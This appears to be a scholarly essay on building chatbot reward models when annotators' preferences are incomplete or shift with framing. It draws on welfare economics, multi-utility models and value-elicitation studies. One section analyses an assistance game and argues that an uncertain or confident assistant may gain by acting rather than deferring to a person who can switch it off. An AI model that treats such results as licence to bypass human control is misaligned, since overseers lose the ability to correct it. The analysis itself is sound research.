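This approach is easiest when everyone agrees that the frame is irrelevant. In the earlier example of order effects, A's true lead was 0.6, and appearing second added one point. A company that pools the labels from both orders gets a gap of about 0.48. If it records the order and adds a term for it to the formula, it gets a gap of 1.6 when A appears second and −0.4 when A appears first. The midpoint is 0.6, the true lead, and the company can then drop the order term before training the chatbot. When the frame is the wording of the question, there is no true lead at the midpoint. The company could weight the two questions equally, but it would be deciding for itself how much each one counts.

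### A choice made in 75% of contexts

Ghafouri and colleagues are willing to train on a weak preference, where an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate into a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. They defend training on such preferences when the contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind, and they exclude non-attitudes and wording effects.

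The defence also depends on where the 75% came from. Suppose annotators prefer the direct response at the end of a shift and the thorough one in the morning, and three-quarters of the labels come from the end of shifts. The 75% then results from the company's work schedule. It would represent users only if the contexts in the data occurred about as often as they do among people asking for advice.

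Training can also turn a weak preference into a strong one. Companies usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and the strength of that penalty is a number β. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a reward gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds of A over B by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Unless the chatbot almost never gave A before, it will now give A nearly every time, including to users in the 25% of contexts where annotators chose B.

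A 75% preference is reasonable to train on if the contexts are legitimate, they match the ones in which people will use the chatbot, and giving everyone the same answer does little harm, which may not be true of advice about quitting a job. If the request shows that the user is in a hurry or has dependants, the reward model should take that as an input. If nothing in the request shows which context applies, and the company can't justify its mix of contexts, it can still train on the comparisons that come out the same way in every fair frame.

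## Setting a training target when preferences are incomplete

A company that trains only on comparisons that come out the same way in every fair frame ends up with a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of responses unranked. Economists have studied what conclusions such a ranking can support, because they face the same difficulty when they judge policies by people's choices and those choices change with the frame.

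### Keeping the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, proposed that a person unambiguously prefers x to y if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that counts. Write S for the set of options on offer, f for the frame and C(S, f) for the options she is willing to choose. Then

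$$x \, P^* \, y \iff y \notin C(S,f) \ \text{ for every admissible } (S,f) \text{ with } x, y \in S$$

The rule covers every set that contains both options. If an annotator picks the direct response A over the thorough response B when she sees only those two, but picks B when a third response is added, she has no unambiguous preference between the two.

One contrary choice leaves a pair unranked, so the resulting ranking is usually incomplete. If annotators pick A under the "useful" wording and B under the "mislead" wording, the pair stays unranked even when 90% of the labels come from the "useful" wording and standard fitting would put A well ahead.

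The word "never" describes what a person is disposed to choose, so a company can't apply it directly to raw labels. An annotator who firmly prefers A but slips 5% of the time will favour A in all of 20 labels only 36% of the time. The company needs a statistical version, such as requiring A to win at least 59 of 100 labels in each frame, which would happen less than 5% of the time if annotators were evenly split. Even then, if A's true share is 65% in each of ten frames, A will pass in any one frame about 91% of the time, but in all ten only about 40% of the time. Some of the gaps in a measured ranking will therefore come from having too few labels.

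The relation can't run in a circle. Suppose x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, all unambiguously. A person offered all three couldn't choose y because x is there, z because y is there, or x because z is there, so she could choose nothing. Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something, which rules the circle out.

Unambiguous preferences need not be transitive, though. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x when offered two options at a time, and picks x when offered all three. She never chooses y when x is available, or z when y is available, so she unambiguously prefers x to y and y to z. But she chooses z when offered only x and z, and x when y is also available, so x and z are unranked.

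If a company had seen only her choices from pairs, the same rule would have produced preferences that run in a circle. The proof requires choices from larger sets, but comparison labels come only from pairs. To get the guarantee, a company must either show some annotators three or more responses at a time or assume that choices within each frame follow a consistent ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel also proved that a rule that never overrules a choice can rank only the pairs that P* already ranks. A rule overrules a choice, which means treating that choice as a mistake, if it ranks x above y even though the person would choose y from some set containing x in an admissible frame.

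### One ranking from many utilities

Suppose each frame applies to every set of responses, and choices within a frame always maximise some score. Bernheim and Rangel proved that response x is then unambiguously preferred to response y exactly when x scores higher in every frame. If adding a decoy changes whether an annotator picks A or B within a single frame, no fixed score describes the choices in that frame, so this test cannot be used.

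Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a more general result in 2004. They considered preferences between lotteries, which suits a chatbot that gives different responses with different probabilities. They dropped completeness and kept four conditions:

- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
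- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q at every step of a sequence of small changes to both, this remains true of the lotteries they approach.

For a finite list of responses, preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

$$p \succeq q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ \ge \ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

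If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains several, p is at least as good as q only when all of them rank it at least as high, and if they disagree about which is better, the pair is unranked.

In the running example, U contains one weighted score for each weight on directness from 0.4 to 0.6. Put aside the decoy from earlier and let C now be a response that scores 6 for directness and 5 for thoroughness:

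| Weight on directness | A (8, 4) | B (5, 7) | C (6, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Each score changes in a straight line as the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.6, so checking those two weights is enough. A and B both beat C at every weight in the range, but A and B remain unranked. Under this target, the company therefore trains the chatbot away from C without picking a single best response. It can pick one if a good enough response turns up, such as one scoring 8 and 5.5. That response gets 6.5 at a weight of 0.4 and 7.0 at 0.6, and it beats both A and B across the range.

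With a wider range of weights, whether C is excluded depends on how the company defines "excluded". Benavoli and colleagues give two definitions. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utilities, and the second keeps only options that come first on at least one of them. If the weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, C beats A at the low end (5.2 to 4.8) and B at the high end (5.8 to 5.4). The first definition therefore keeps C, since neither A nor B beats it at every weight. The second drops C because no weight makes it the best of the three.

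Bernheim and Rangel's rule also keeps C here, and they defend keeping options that nobody picks when the full set is available. In an example loosely based on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam over any one other flavour, but buys nothing when she is offered thirty flavours. Her choices could mean that buying nothing is best for her, or that strawberry is best and the thirty jars overwhelmed her.

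An unranked pair can also mean that the company hasn't asked enough questions. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with every ranking a person might have and call one option "necessarily preferred" if it comes out ahead in every ranking that fits her answers so far. The mathematics is the same, but the person may have a firm weight of 0.55 that the company hasn't found yet. More answers would then shrink the range. If her preferences are incomplete, the range stops shrinking, and further questions only show which frame she is in.

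### Choosing between the responses that remain

The chatbot still has to send the user something, but the usual ways to choose between A and B all rely on something that was not in the annotators' preferences.

| Rule | Result at weight 0.4 / 0.6 | What the rule adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any undominated response | 5.6 / 6.4 (A) or 6.2 / 5.8 (B) | Whatever happens to settle the pick |
| Smallest worst-case regret | A and B tie | A common scale across weights |
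| Fair coin | 5.9 / 6.1 on average | The odds |
| Ask the user | 6.2 / 6.4, less the cost of asking | The user's answer and the wording of the question |
| Always the more direct response | 5.6 / 6.4 | A reason to favour directness |

If the training target allows any undominated response, the chatbot's existing habits determine which one it gives, so the target isn't neutral. If the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, B 15% and the dominated response C 25%, and training removes C but keeps the ratio of A to B, it will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. Wang thinks arbitrary picking is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Deciding whether to leave a job to start a business is closer to the student's choice.

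Worst-case regret is the most a response could fall short of the best one available. A falls short by 0.6 if the weight is 0.4, and B falls short by the same amount if the weight is 0.6, so they tie. But the preferences don't fix the scale of the scores. Doubling every score at weight 0.6 doesn't change anyone's ranking, but it raises B's worst-case regret to 1.2, so A is now chosen.

The rule's choice also depends on which other responses are available. If the company adds back D, the exhaustive response that scored 2 and 10, D gets 6.8 at weight 0.4. This raises A's worst regret to 1.2 while B's stays at 0.6, so B now wins. If the company instead adds a very blunt response that scores 10 and 2, A wins. The rule therefore reproduces the compromise effect, even though a company might adopt it to avoid the quirks of human choice.

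Tossing a coin between A and B cuts the worst-case average regret from 0.6 to 0.3, but each user still gets either A or B, and it may be the one that suits her less. The preferences also don't determine what the odds should be. If q is the chance of A, the average score is 6.2 − 0.6q at the low weight and 5.8 + 0.6q at the high one. Raising q therefore lowers the score at the low weight and raises it at the high one, so every value of q from 0 to 1 is undominated.

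Asking the user can provide real information. If half of all users have a weight of 0.4 and half a weight of 0.6, A and B both average 6.0, and asking first raises the average to 6.3. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption lowers the score by less than 0.3 points, assuming that points mean the same for different users. But a user with no settled weight may answer differently depending on whether the chatbot asks "Do you want a clear recommendation?" or "Do you want the full picture?" Letting a person choose her own frame doesn't solve this problem, because Bernheim and Rangel count a choice between frames as another choice made within a frame.

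By using a fixed convention, the company admits that it is adding something to the preferences it collected. Always sending the more direct response treats everyone as if the weight were above 0.5. A narrower convention might send the thorough response only when a decision is hard to reverse, so a user asking about resigning from a job would get B and one choosing a restaurant would get A. Unlike a coin flip or an inherited habit, a convention like this lets users learn what to expect and gives critics a reason they can argue with.

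### What a single score does to unranked pairs

A single reward score can be consistent with every unambiguous preference in the example, since any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 puts C last. But no single score can represent A and B as unranked. The closest a score can come is a tie. A+, the improved version of A from earlier, is also unranked against B, so it would have to tie with B too. A+ would then tie with A, although everyone prefers A+.

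So training with one score fills the gap with an invented preference, which can be strong. Take the earlier formula for how training turns a gap in scores into odds, keep β at 0.1, and suppose the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often:

| Weight built into the score | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
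| 0.55 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 95% |

The share counts only occasions when the chatbot gives A or B. The annotators consider all three weights defensible, and the company's choice among them determines what nearly every user sees.

Dropping the unranked pairs from the data doesn't solve the problem. If the remaining labels only rank A and B above C, they don't determine the gap between A and B, and the reward model will still assign one by generalising from other requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing preferences with several utilities, or with a range of values for each option, instead of a single reward.

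A company could keep several scores and train only on improvements that all of them support. For a new response y and the chatbot's current response b, it could use the smallest gain across the weights:

$$g(y) = \min_{w} \left[ u_w(y) - u_w(b) \right]$$

If the chatbot currently gives B, then A has a gain of −0.6, C has −0.8, and the response scoring 8 and 5.5 has +0.3. Training would keep B until that better response was available. If the chatbot had started with A, training would have kept A instead. Truman Bewley proposed a similar principle for people in 1986, in which someone with incomplete preferences keeps what she has unless an alternative is better by every standard she accepts. The principle prevents unwarranted changes, but it favors the first version of the chatbot only because it came first.

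### When an assistant should hand the decision back

A system can also leave the choice to the person. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an assistance game, in which an assistant tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The assistant has found a new action and compares it with the status quo. It can take the action at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

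Suppose a person has a single utility function, and the new action is equally likely to gain her one point or lose her one. Acting then averages 0, the same as doing nothing. If the assistant defers to her and she can always tell whether the action would help, she allows it only when it would, so deferring averages 0.5. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, deferring still averages 0.4. But if the assistant is certain that the action gains a point, acting yields 1 and deferring only 0.9, because she might wrongly block the action. An assistant that is certain about the person's utility and thinks she makes mistakes therefore never defers.

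When a person is forced to choose between options she cannot compare, her choices look like mistakes to the assistant, so Benavoli and colleagues let her report that the options are incomparable. The payoff then has one number for each of her utilities, and she allows the assistant's action only if it is better than the status quo on all of them. They conclude that if she follows this rule, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is better for her than deferring on every utility.

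That holds when the assistant knows her utilities, but the claim appears to be too strong when it doesn't. Suppose the action gains 10 points on one of two utilities and loses 1 on the other, and the assistant can't tell which is which. Either way, she can't rank the action against the status quo, so she switches the assistant off, and deferring yields 0 on both utilities. Acting yields an average of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 on each, so it dominates deferring. The proof uses an inequality that would hold if she could get the better result on each utility separately, but she has to accept or reject the whole action. Reporting incomparability therefore protects her control over an assistant that knows what she values. With an uncertain assistant, her control also depends on what happens when she can't rank the options, because automatically keeping the status quo can make deferring look worse than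 acting.

The other assumptions are also strong. The assistant's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, both sides know the rules of the game, the person reports honestly, and communication carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge work showing that the guarantees can fail when the person and the assistant hold different beliefs about the world.

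In 1,000 simulations of the simpler game with one utility, the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while assistants that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A standard reward model resembles the first kind because it outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty.

### How much the relation ranks

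How much unanimity can rank depends on how far the frames disagree and how many qualities matter, though a common complaint is that it ranks almost nothing. Suppose the difference between two responses is equally likely to point in any direction on a chart of directness against thoroughness. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, unanimity leaves only about 13% of pairs unranked. If the company admits one more wording that leads people to a weight of 0.9, the figure rises to 28%. If every weight from 0 to 1 counts, it is 50%.

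When more qualities count, far fewer pairs can be ranked. If there are ten independent qualities and any weights are acceptable, one response beats the other only when it is better on all ten, which happens in about 0.2% of pairs. Wang shows how weak this test is with an extreme example, in which preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, because the cake is better on one dimension. Nearly everyone's weights would put preventing the Holocaust first, so a company needs annotators to narrow the range of acceptable weights as well as list the qualities.

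Bernheim and Rangel reply that people's choices are usually quite orderly, and that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as the inconsistencies shrink. They apply it to a 2003 finding by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec that an arbitrary number can shift what people will pay for things while their valuations stay orderly relative to one another. The number plays the same role as the weight on directness. Only its highest and lowest effects matter, and together they still rule out many options.

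A partial ranking can rule out some options even when it leaves a hard choice among the rest. Wang describes a study that used historical American records to simulate hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers. The researchers compared the rules on several measures, including total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They could discard any rule that another rule beat on every measure, and they left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

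Modeling people's mistakes, instead of requiring every frame to agree, doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out that a well-known model of people who notice only some of their options can leave pairs unranked, even with data on choices from many different sets. The paper shows that price changes can supply the missing rankings in one kind of two-option choice, but annotators comparing responses face no prices.

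### Who decides which frames count

Dropping a frame can add rankings but never remove them, because fewer choices are left that could contradict a ranking. A company will find A unambiguously better if it drops the "mislead" wording, or B if it drops the "useful" wording. Anyone who wants a decisive target therefore has a motive to find fault with the frames that prevent one.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish a frame from a feature of an option by asking whether the thing in question would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's colour would, so it is a feature, while the time at which a person chooses is part of the frame because it describes the act of choosing. They put hunger in a third category, as a circumstance that affects how good an option is for the person.

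This test suits chatbot training because the company chooses a response on the user's behalf. A response's length is a feature, since the user will have to read it, while its position on the annotator's screen is part of the frame. The user's hurry should influence the response, but an annotator's hurry at the end of a shift should not.

The test doesn't determine which frames should count. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses y over x a day ahead, but x over y on the day. One observer trusts the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in. Another trusts the later one because only then could the person properly appreciate the reward. The choices alone don't show which observer is right. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but want the reasons stated openly. A company could publish which wordings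 it excluded and why, with the ranking before and after, so that outsiders can see how much the exclusions changed the target.

### Whether a true preference lies beneath the frames

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised what they called preference purification, in which economists try to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the preferences underneath. They said this assumes that people have an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by psychological errors.

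Their argument uses a cafeteria where people take more of whatever is at the front. One customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first, and it is hard to say what error in reasoning he has made. Removing all his errors would therefore not necessarily give him the same preference in every frame. An annotator who wants directness under one wording and thoroughness under another may be in the same position.

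Daniel Hausman replied that year that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Bernheim and Rangel can offer a different defence, because they say choices should guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Bernheim likewise defines welfare by choice instead of by underlying aims or well-being. Unanimity across frames doesn't require a hidden ranking, and it leaves cake and fruit unranked for the cafeteria customer, as Bernheim's critics would expect.

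The objection is stronger when an analyst excludes frames as mistaken, because calling a choice a mistake seems to require a standard that the choice failed to meet. Bernheim responded in 2016 by proposing to exclude choices only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. A company can check for such misunderstandings without knowing anyone's true preference. If an annotator chose response A because she thought it covered health insurance, and it doesn't, her label reflects a factual error. But an annotator who understood both responses and both wordings has made no such error, so this standard gives no reason to exclude either wording.

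Sugden would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than try to work out what people really prefer. For a chatbot, that favours making both responses easy to get, for instance by giving the direct one and offering the longer one. This works for advice about a job but helps less when the chatbot has to take a single action, such as sending an email.

### Whether gaps in a ranking invite exploitation

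Someone with incomplete preferences seems vulnerable to a simple swindle. She holds A+, which scores 8 and 4.5. A trader offers her B for it, and she accepts because she can't rank the two. The trader then offers her A for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has A, which is worse than A+ at every weight.

Bernheim and Rangel proved that nobody can run a money pump on a planner who accepts only swaps to an option that is unambiguously at least as good. Neither of these trades meets that condition, and the proof doesn't cover someone who trades freely between unranked options.

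Incomplete preferences allow her to make both trades but don't require her to make either. Michael Mandler pointed out in 2005 that people can avoid this kind of loss by keeping what they have when they can't rank it against an alternative. She could also remember what she gave up and refuse anything unambiguously worse. She might then trade A+ for B, but she would refuse to trade B for A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work of this kind in arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking everything. The drawback of remembering is that her choices depend on her history, since someone who had started with B could reasonably accept A.

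A company can end up worse off in the same way with no trader involved. Suppose one version of its chatbot gives A+, the next gives B and the one after that gives A. Each new version passes a test that rejects only versions unambiguously worse than the one before, yet the third is plainly worse than the first. The company should therefore compare each new version with all the earlier ones.

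## Asking for reasons, values or deliberation instead of bare comparisons

A company that finds gaps in its annotators' preferences can design its training to work despite them, or it can try to fill them by asking for more than a comparison. It might ask annotators for their reasons, interview people about their values, or seek agreement on how a chatbot ought to behave instead of asking what people prefer. These questions help people form a view, but they also give whoever asks them more ways to influence it.

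### Building a preference on purpose

Decision researchers encountered this problem in surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people can care a great deal about a lake without having a price in mind for it. They cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both groups gave nearly the same multiples. They rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the $1,000,000 standard and 0.89 times the $10,000 standard, which implies a cost of either $910,000 or $8,900. People apparently knew which deaths they considered worse but had no dollar value for them.

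Gregory and colleagues proposed building the valuation together with the people affected, in four steps:

- List what matters. Between three and ten small groups with different interests say what they care about, such as scenery, health and jobs, and experts supply the facts.
- Score and weigh. People score the possible outcomes on each item from 0 to 100, then say how much a full move along one scale is worth compared with another.
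- Add up the weighted scores and convert the total to dollars.
- Vary the scores and weights to see which ones change the answer.

The weighing step includes consistency checks. Suppose an annotator says that the full range of directness matters 1.5 times as much as the full range of thoroughness, and that thoroughness matters twice as much as warmth. Directness should then matter three times as much as warmth. If she says it matters only twice as much, she has to revise at least one of the three ratios. When only directness and thoroughness are considered, her ratio of 1.5 to 1 gives directness the weight of 0.6 that favours response A, the direct answer about leaving a job. The last step would show that A's lead disappears when the two qualities count equally, so the company would know to examine her judgement of their relative importance.

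The procedure involves fewer than 100 people, instead of the hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey, but goes into more depth with each. Nobody had yet used it to put a price on environmental damage. Gregory and colleagues concede that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited". They defend their method partly because it records each step, so outsiders can see what participants did and did not consider.

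The list of what matters can still introduce framing effects. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people give an attribute more total weight when it is split into parts. If a company divides thoroughness into savings, insurance and market conditions but leaves directness whole, thoroughness will probably gain weight. In the last step, the analyst goes back to groups that disagree and asks whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. This could clear up a misunderstanding, but it could also just pressure people to agree.

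Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, called for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding known faults in the way people construct preferences. They say the code has to fit its purpose, whether design or prediction. By that reasoning, a company that wants to predict which answer hurried users will pick should make its annotators hurry, while a company deciding what good advice looks like should give them time.

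*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a trial of the idea with two managers of oyster habitats, who practised the weighing tasks on a familiar decision before applying them to the real one. Their weights did not seem to show the prominence effect seen in the road-safety study. With so few participants, the trial shows only that the procedure is workable.

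### Practice on hard choices

If people construct preferences when they are new to something, experience might make those preferences stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested which kinds of experience do this. They had 84 students judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the points, worth money, that students earned for listening. In 20 practice rounds, some students only read descriptions of the noises and some also heard them. Others chose between two noises, where either one was plainly worse or there was a real trade-off. Everyone then chose between every pair of ten new noises, 45 choices in all, and divided 100 points among the ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later gave the chosen noise fewer points than the rejected one.

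Students who had practised on easy choices were significantly more confident afterwards than those who had practised on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that this confidence was misplaced and that hard trade-offs steadied preferences fastest. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than the summary suggests, because total violations did not differ significantly in any of the planned comparisons between groups. The claim rests on how violations changed over the 45 choices. They fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices, which would make sense if that group's preferences had already settled.

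In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Of the first six choices, 60% contradicted the final ratings, compared with 49% of the last six. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so these preferences were still far from firm. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which could have raised the agreement without any learning.

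The finding about confidence may be the more useful one for annotators. Training them on pairs with an obvious winner may make them more confident without making their judgments more consistent. Practice on pairs like A and B might help more, but the choice of practice pairs could also determine how much weight annotators end up giving to directness.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

The easiest change is to have annotators state their criteria or give a reason before they judge. This adds perhaps a minute to each task, and there is little evidence so far that it makes labels more stable.

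*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read pairs of responses and asked for the main reason behind each choice, such as accuracy or concision. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. The link between the stated reasons and agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Closely matched responses could cause both the switching and the disagreement, so these results don't show that rereading or giving reasons produces agreement.

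Discussing the criteria seems to help more. For *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two annotators scored whether an answer ignored a person's stated preference (0), met it superficially (1) or let it shape the answer (2). Their chance-corrected agreement was initially 0.27 out of 1. They then discussed the boundaries between scores and rescored the same items. This time they gave identical scores 80% of the time, and the agreement statistic was probably between 0.52 and 0.87. New items would have been a stricter test, because both annotators had already thought about these.

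Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster tended to choose different posters from those who didn't, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. The usual explanation is that people asked for reasons favour whatever they can easily put into words. An annotator asked for reasons may reward a response for the points she can list and overlook a tone that would grate on the user. People will also fluently justify choices they never made, so a good reason is weak evidence of a stable preference.

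A company could test whether giving reasons makes choices more consistent on its own task by randomly assigning annotators to give reasons or not, then showing both groups the same pairs again. If about 68% of bare comparisons get the same answer the second time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the company would need about 300 independent repeats in each group to detect a rise to 78%.

### Interviewing people about their values

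Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people about their values instead of asking them to judge responses. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants one that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

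They recruited 500 people who matched the American population by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three user requests:

- a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion
- a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework
- someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used

GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the person answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule protects or asked about a time when the person had lived by it. It turned the answers into a "values card", which the person could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

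Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants judged whether the character had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it against other concerns. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They left about 4% of conflicts unranked.

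In the job example, one person's card might be about helping the user act on a decision she has already made, and another's about protecting her from downsides she can't see. People on both sides might vote for a third card, about speaking plainly once the irreversible risks have been explained. The company could also learn from that card what sort of response to write, which it can't learn from a click on A or B.

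The median participant finished in 15 minutes, so the three requests took roughly 125 hours of people's time. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top. This approval does not show that their answers were stable. To test that, someone would have to interview the same people again with a reworded request or a different AI model and see whether they produced the same cards.

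Participants endorsed values from the other two requests about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that people will approve of a well-written card almost regardless of the situation.

The stories are the most obvious way for framing effects to return. GPT-4 generated the proposals for which values might improve on others, and wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The finished graph contained only one small cycle, but this is weak evidence of agreement if most stories ran in one direction, because participants would have had few chances to create cycles. A fairer test would give half of them a story in which the character moves from value X to value Y, and the other half an equally good story in which she moves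 from Y to X. If majorities called both moves wise, the direction of the arrow in the graph would depend on which story participants read. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results.

### Whether a considered preference has more authority

Both reason-giving and interviews assume that a preference formed after reflection deserves more weight than a quick one. Klingefjord and colleagues base their argument for this on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought people could recognise some changes of mind as gains in understanding without appealing to an ultimate moral rule. A person who has made such a change no longer needs the old value, because the new one covers what was right about it. If an annotator picked A and then changed her answer after noticing that A omits health insurance, hardly anyone would prefer her first answer.

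The opposing view is that reflection is just another frame that influences the answer. The poster experiment suggests that reflection can lead people to choose things they will enjoy less later. People can also reach different conclusions depending on what they think of first, such as which friend's story the annotator happens to remember.

Wang raises a further difficulty, though not as an objection to reflection. On this account, people who have no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If so, the annotator's conclusion may well have authority over her own life, but it is much less clear why it should bind a user who faces the same choice and could reasonably decide the other way.

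Whether the company should prefer the later answer therefore depends on what the reflection changed. It should if the reflection corrected a mistake about what the responses say or what would follow from them. If the reflection only changed how much weight the annotator gave to two qualities, the company should check whether reflection that starts from the opposite consideration leads to the same answer. If it doesn't, the pair is still unranked, however carefully each annotator thought. For some purposes, such as judging whether a reply sounds condescending, the quick reaction is the right thing to measure.

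### Training towards the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be treated as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. When someone's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is also unclear which ones an AI system should satisfy. They would instead have each system meet the standards appropriate to its social role, as we expect doctors and teachers to do. A general-purpose chatbot would have to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in them should help negotiate.

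Under this approach, the annotator judges whether a response meets a standard that others have agreed on, rather than saying which response she prefers all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training mixes up these two kinds of judgement.

People can sometimes apply written standards quite consistently. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether AI responses violated one of nine requirements, including one about flattery, and agreed on 86.7% of 180 cases. This figure measures agreement between people, not the stability of each person's judgments, and it doesn't show how different wording would have changed the results.

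In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators read the same policy and judged whether an AI agent dealing with customers had followed it. They agreed only 65% of the time. They then met and settled on a rule that only the final outcome counts, even if the agent had made a mistake and fixed it along the way. When they judged the cases again with this one sentence added, both found the agent compliant more often, although the policy and the agent's conduct hadn't changed. A rule that counted every mistake would presumably have led them to find it compliant less often.

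Evaluators still have to interpret criteria that the affected community helped draft. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), outsiders applied such criteria to pictures of objects including guide canes and traditional Indian boats. They disagreed about whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative" and whether a boat was suitably long and narrow. Simple rewording might have resolved some disagreements, but other criteria left too much open to interpretation.

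Wang argues that role norms also fail to rank some options, so moving from preferences to norms doesn't solve the original problem. This could happen even if every expert accepted the same norms, because they could also agree that no single way of weighting those norms is correct. Suppose a good assistant must give clear advice and must mention any risk that could change the decision. Those norms count against A if it leaves out health insurance, but they don't determine whether a blunter or a fuller response is better when both mention it.

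Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a reasonable answer to Wang's objection, since they never required a complete ranking. A norm can exclude some responses and specify what the assistant should do when several remain, such as ask the user. The objection does succeed against anyone who expects norms to identify one best response every time.

Wang's own suggestion is compatible with this answer. Wang proposes giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and having it flag a choice as hard when the models disagree. Agreed norms could supply the range of weights, though Wang has not tested the proposal.

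The two sides also disagree about who would be in charge. Wang worries that alternatives to preference data rely more on experts and so are less democratic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the norms, which would address this worry if the negotiations produced specific norms. Klingefjord and colleagues give a discouraging example from an earlier project that asked the public to vote on principles for a chatbot. One principle with broad support was that the AI "should always do the right thing". People can agree on a principle like that because it leaves every hard choice to whoever applies it later.

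### When the interviewer steers

Even a neutral question can change what a person wants. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, explain this by arguing that people construct preferences from what they can recall. People choosing what to keep look for good points first, while those choosing what to reject start with bad points, and whatever comes to mind early makes competing thoughts harder to retrieve. They cite research in which people who had answered one question about whether they intended to buy a computer bought about a third more computers over the following months.

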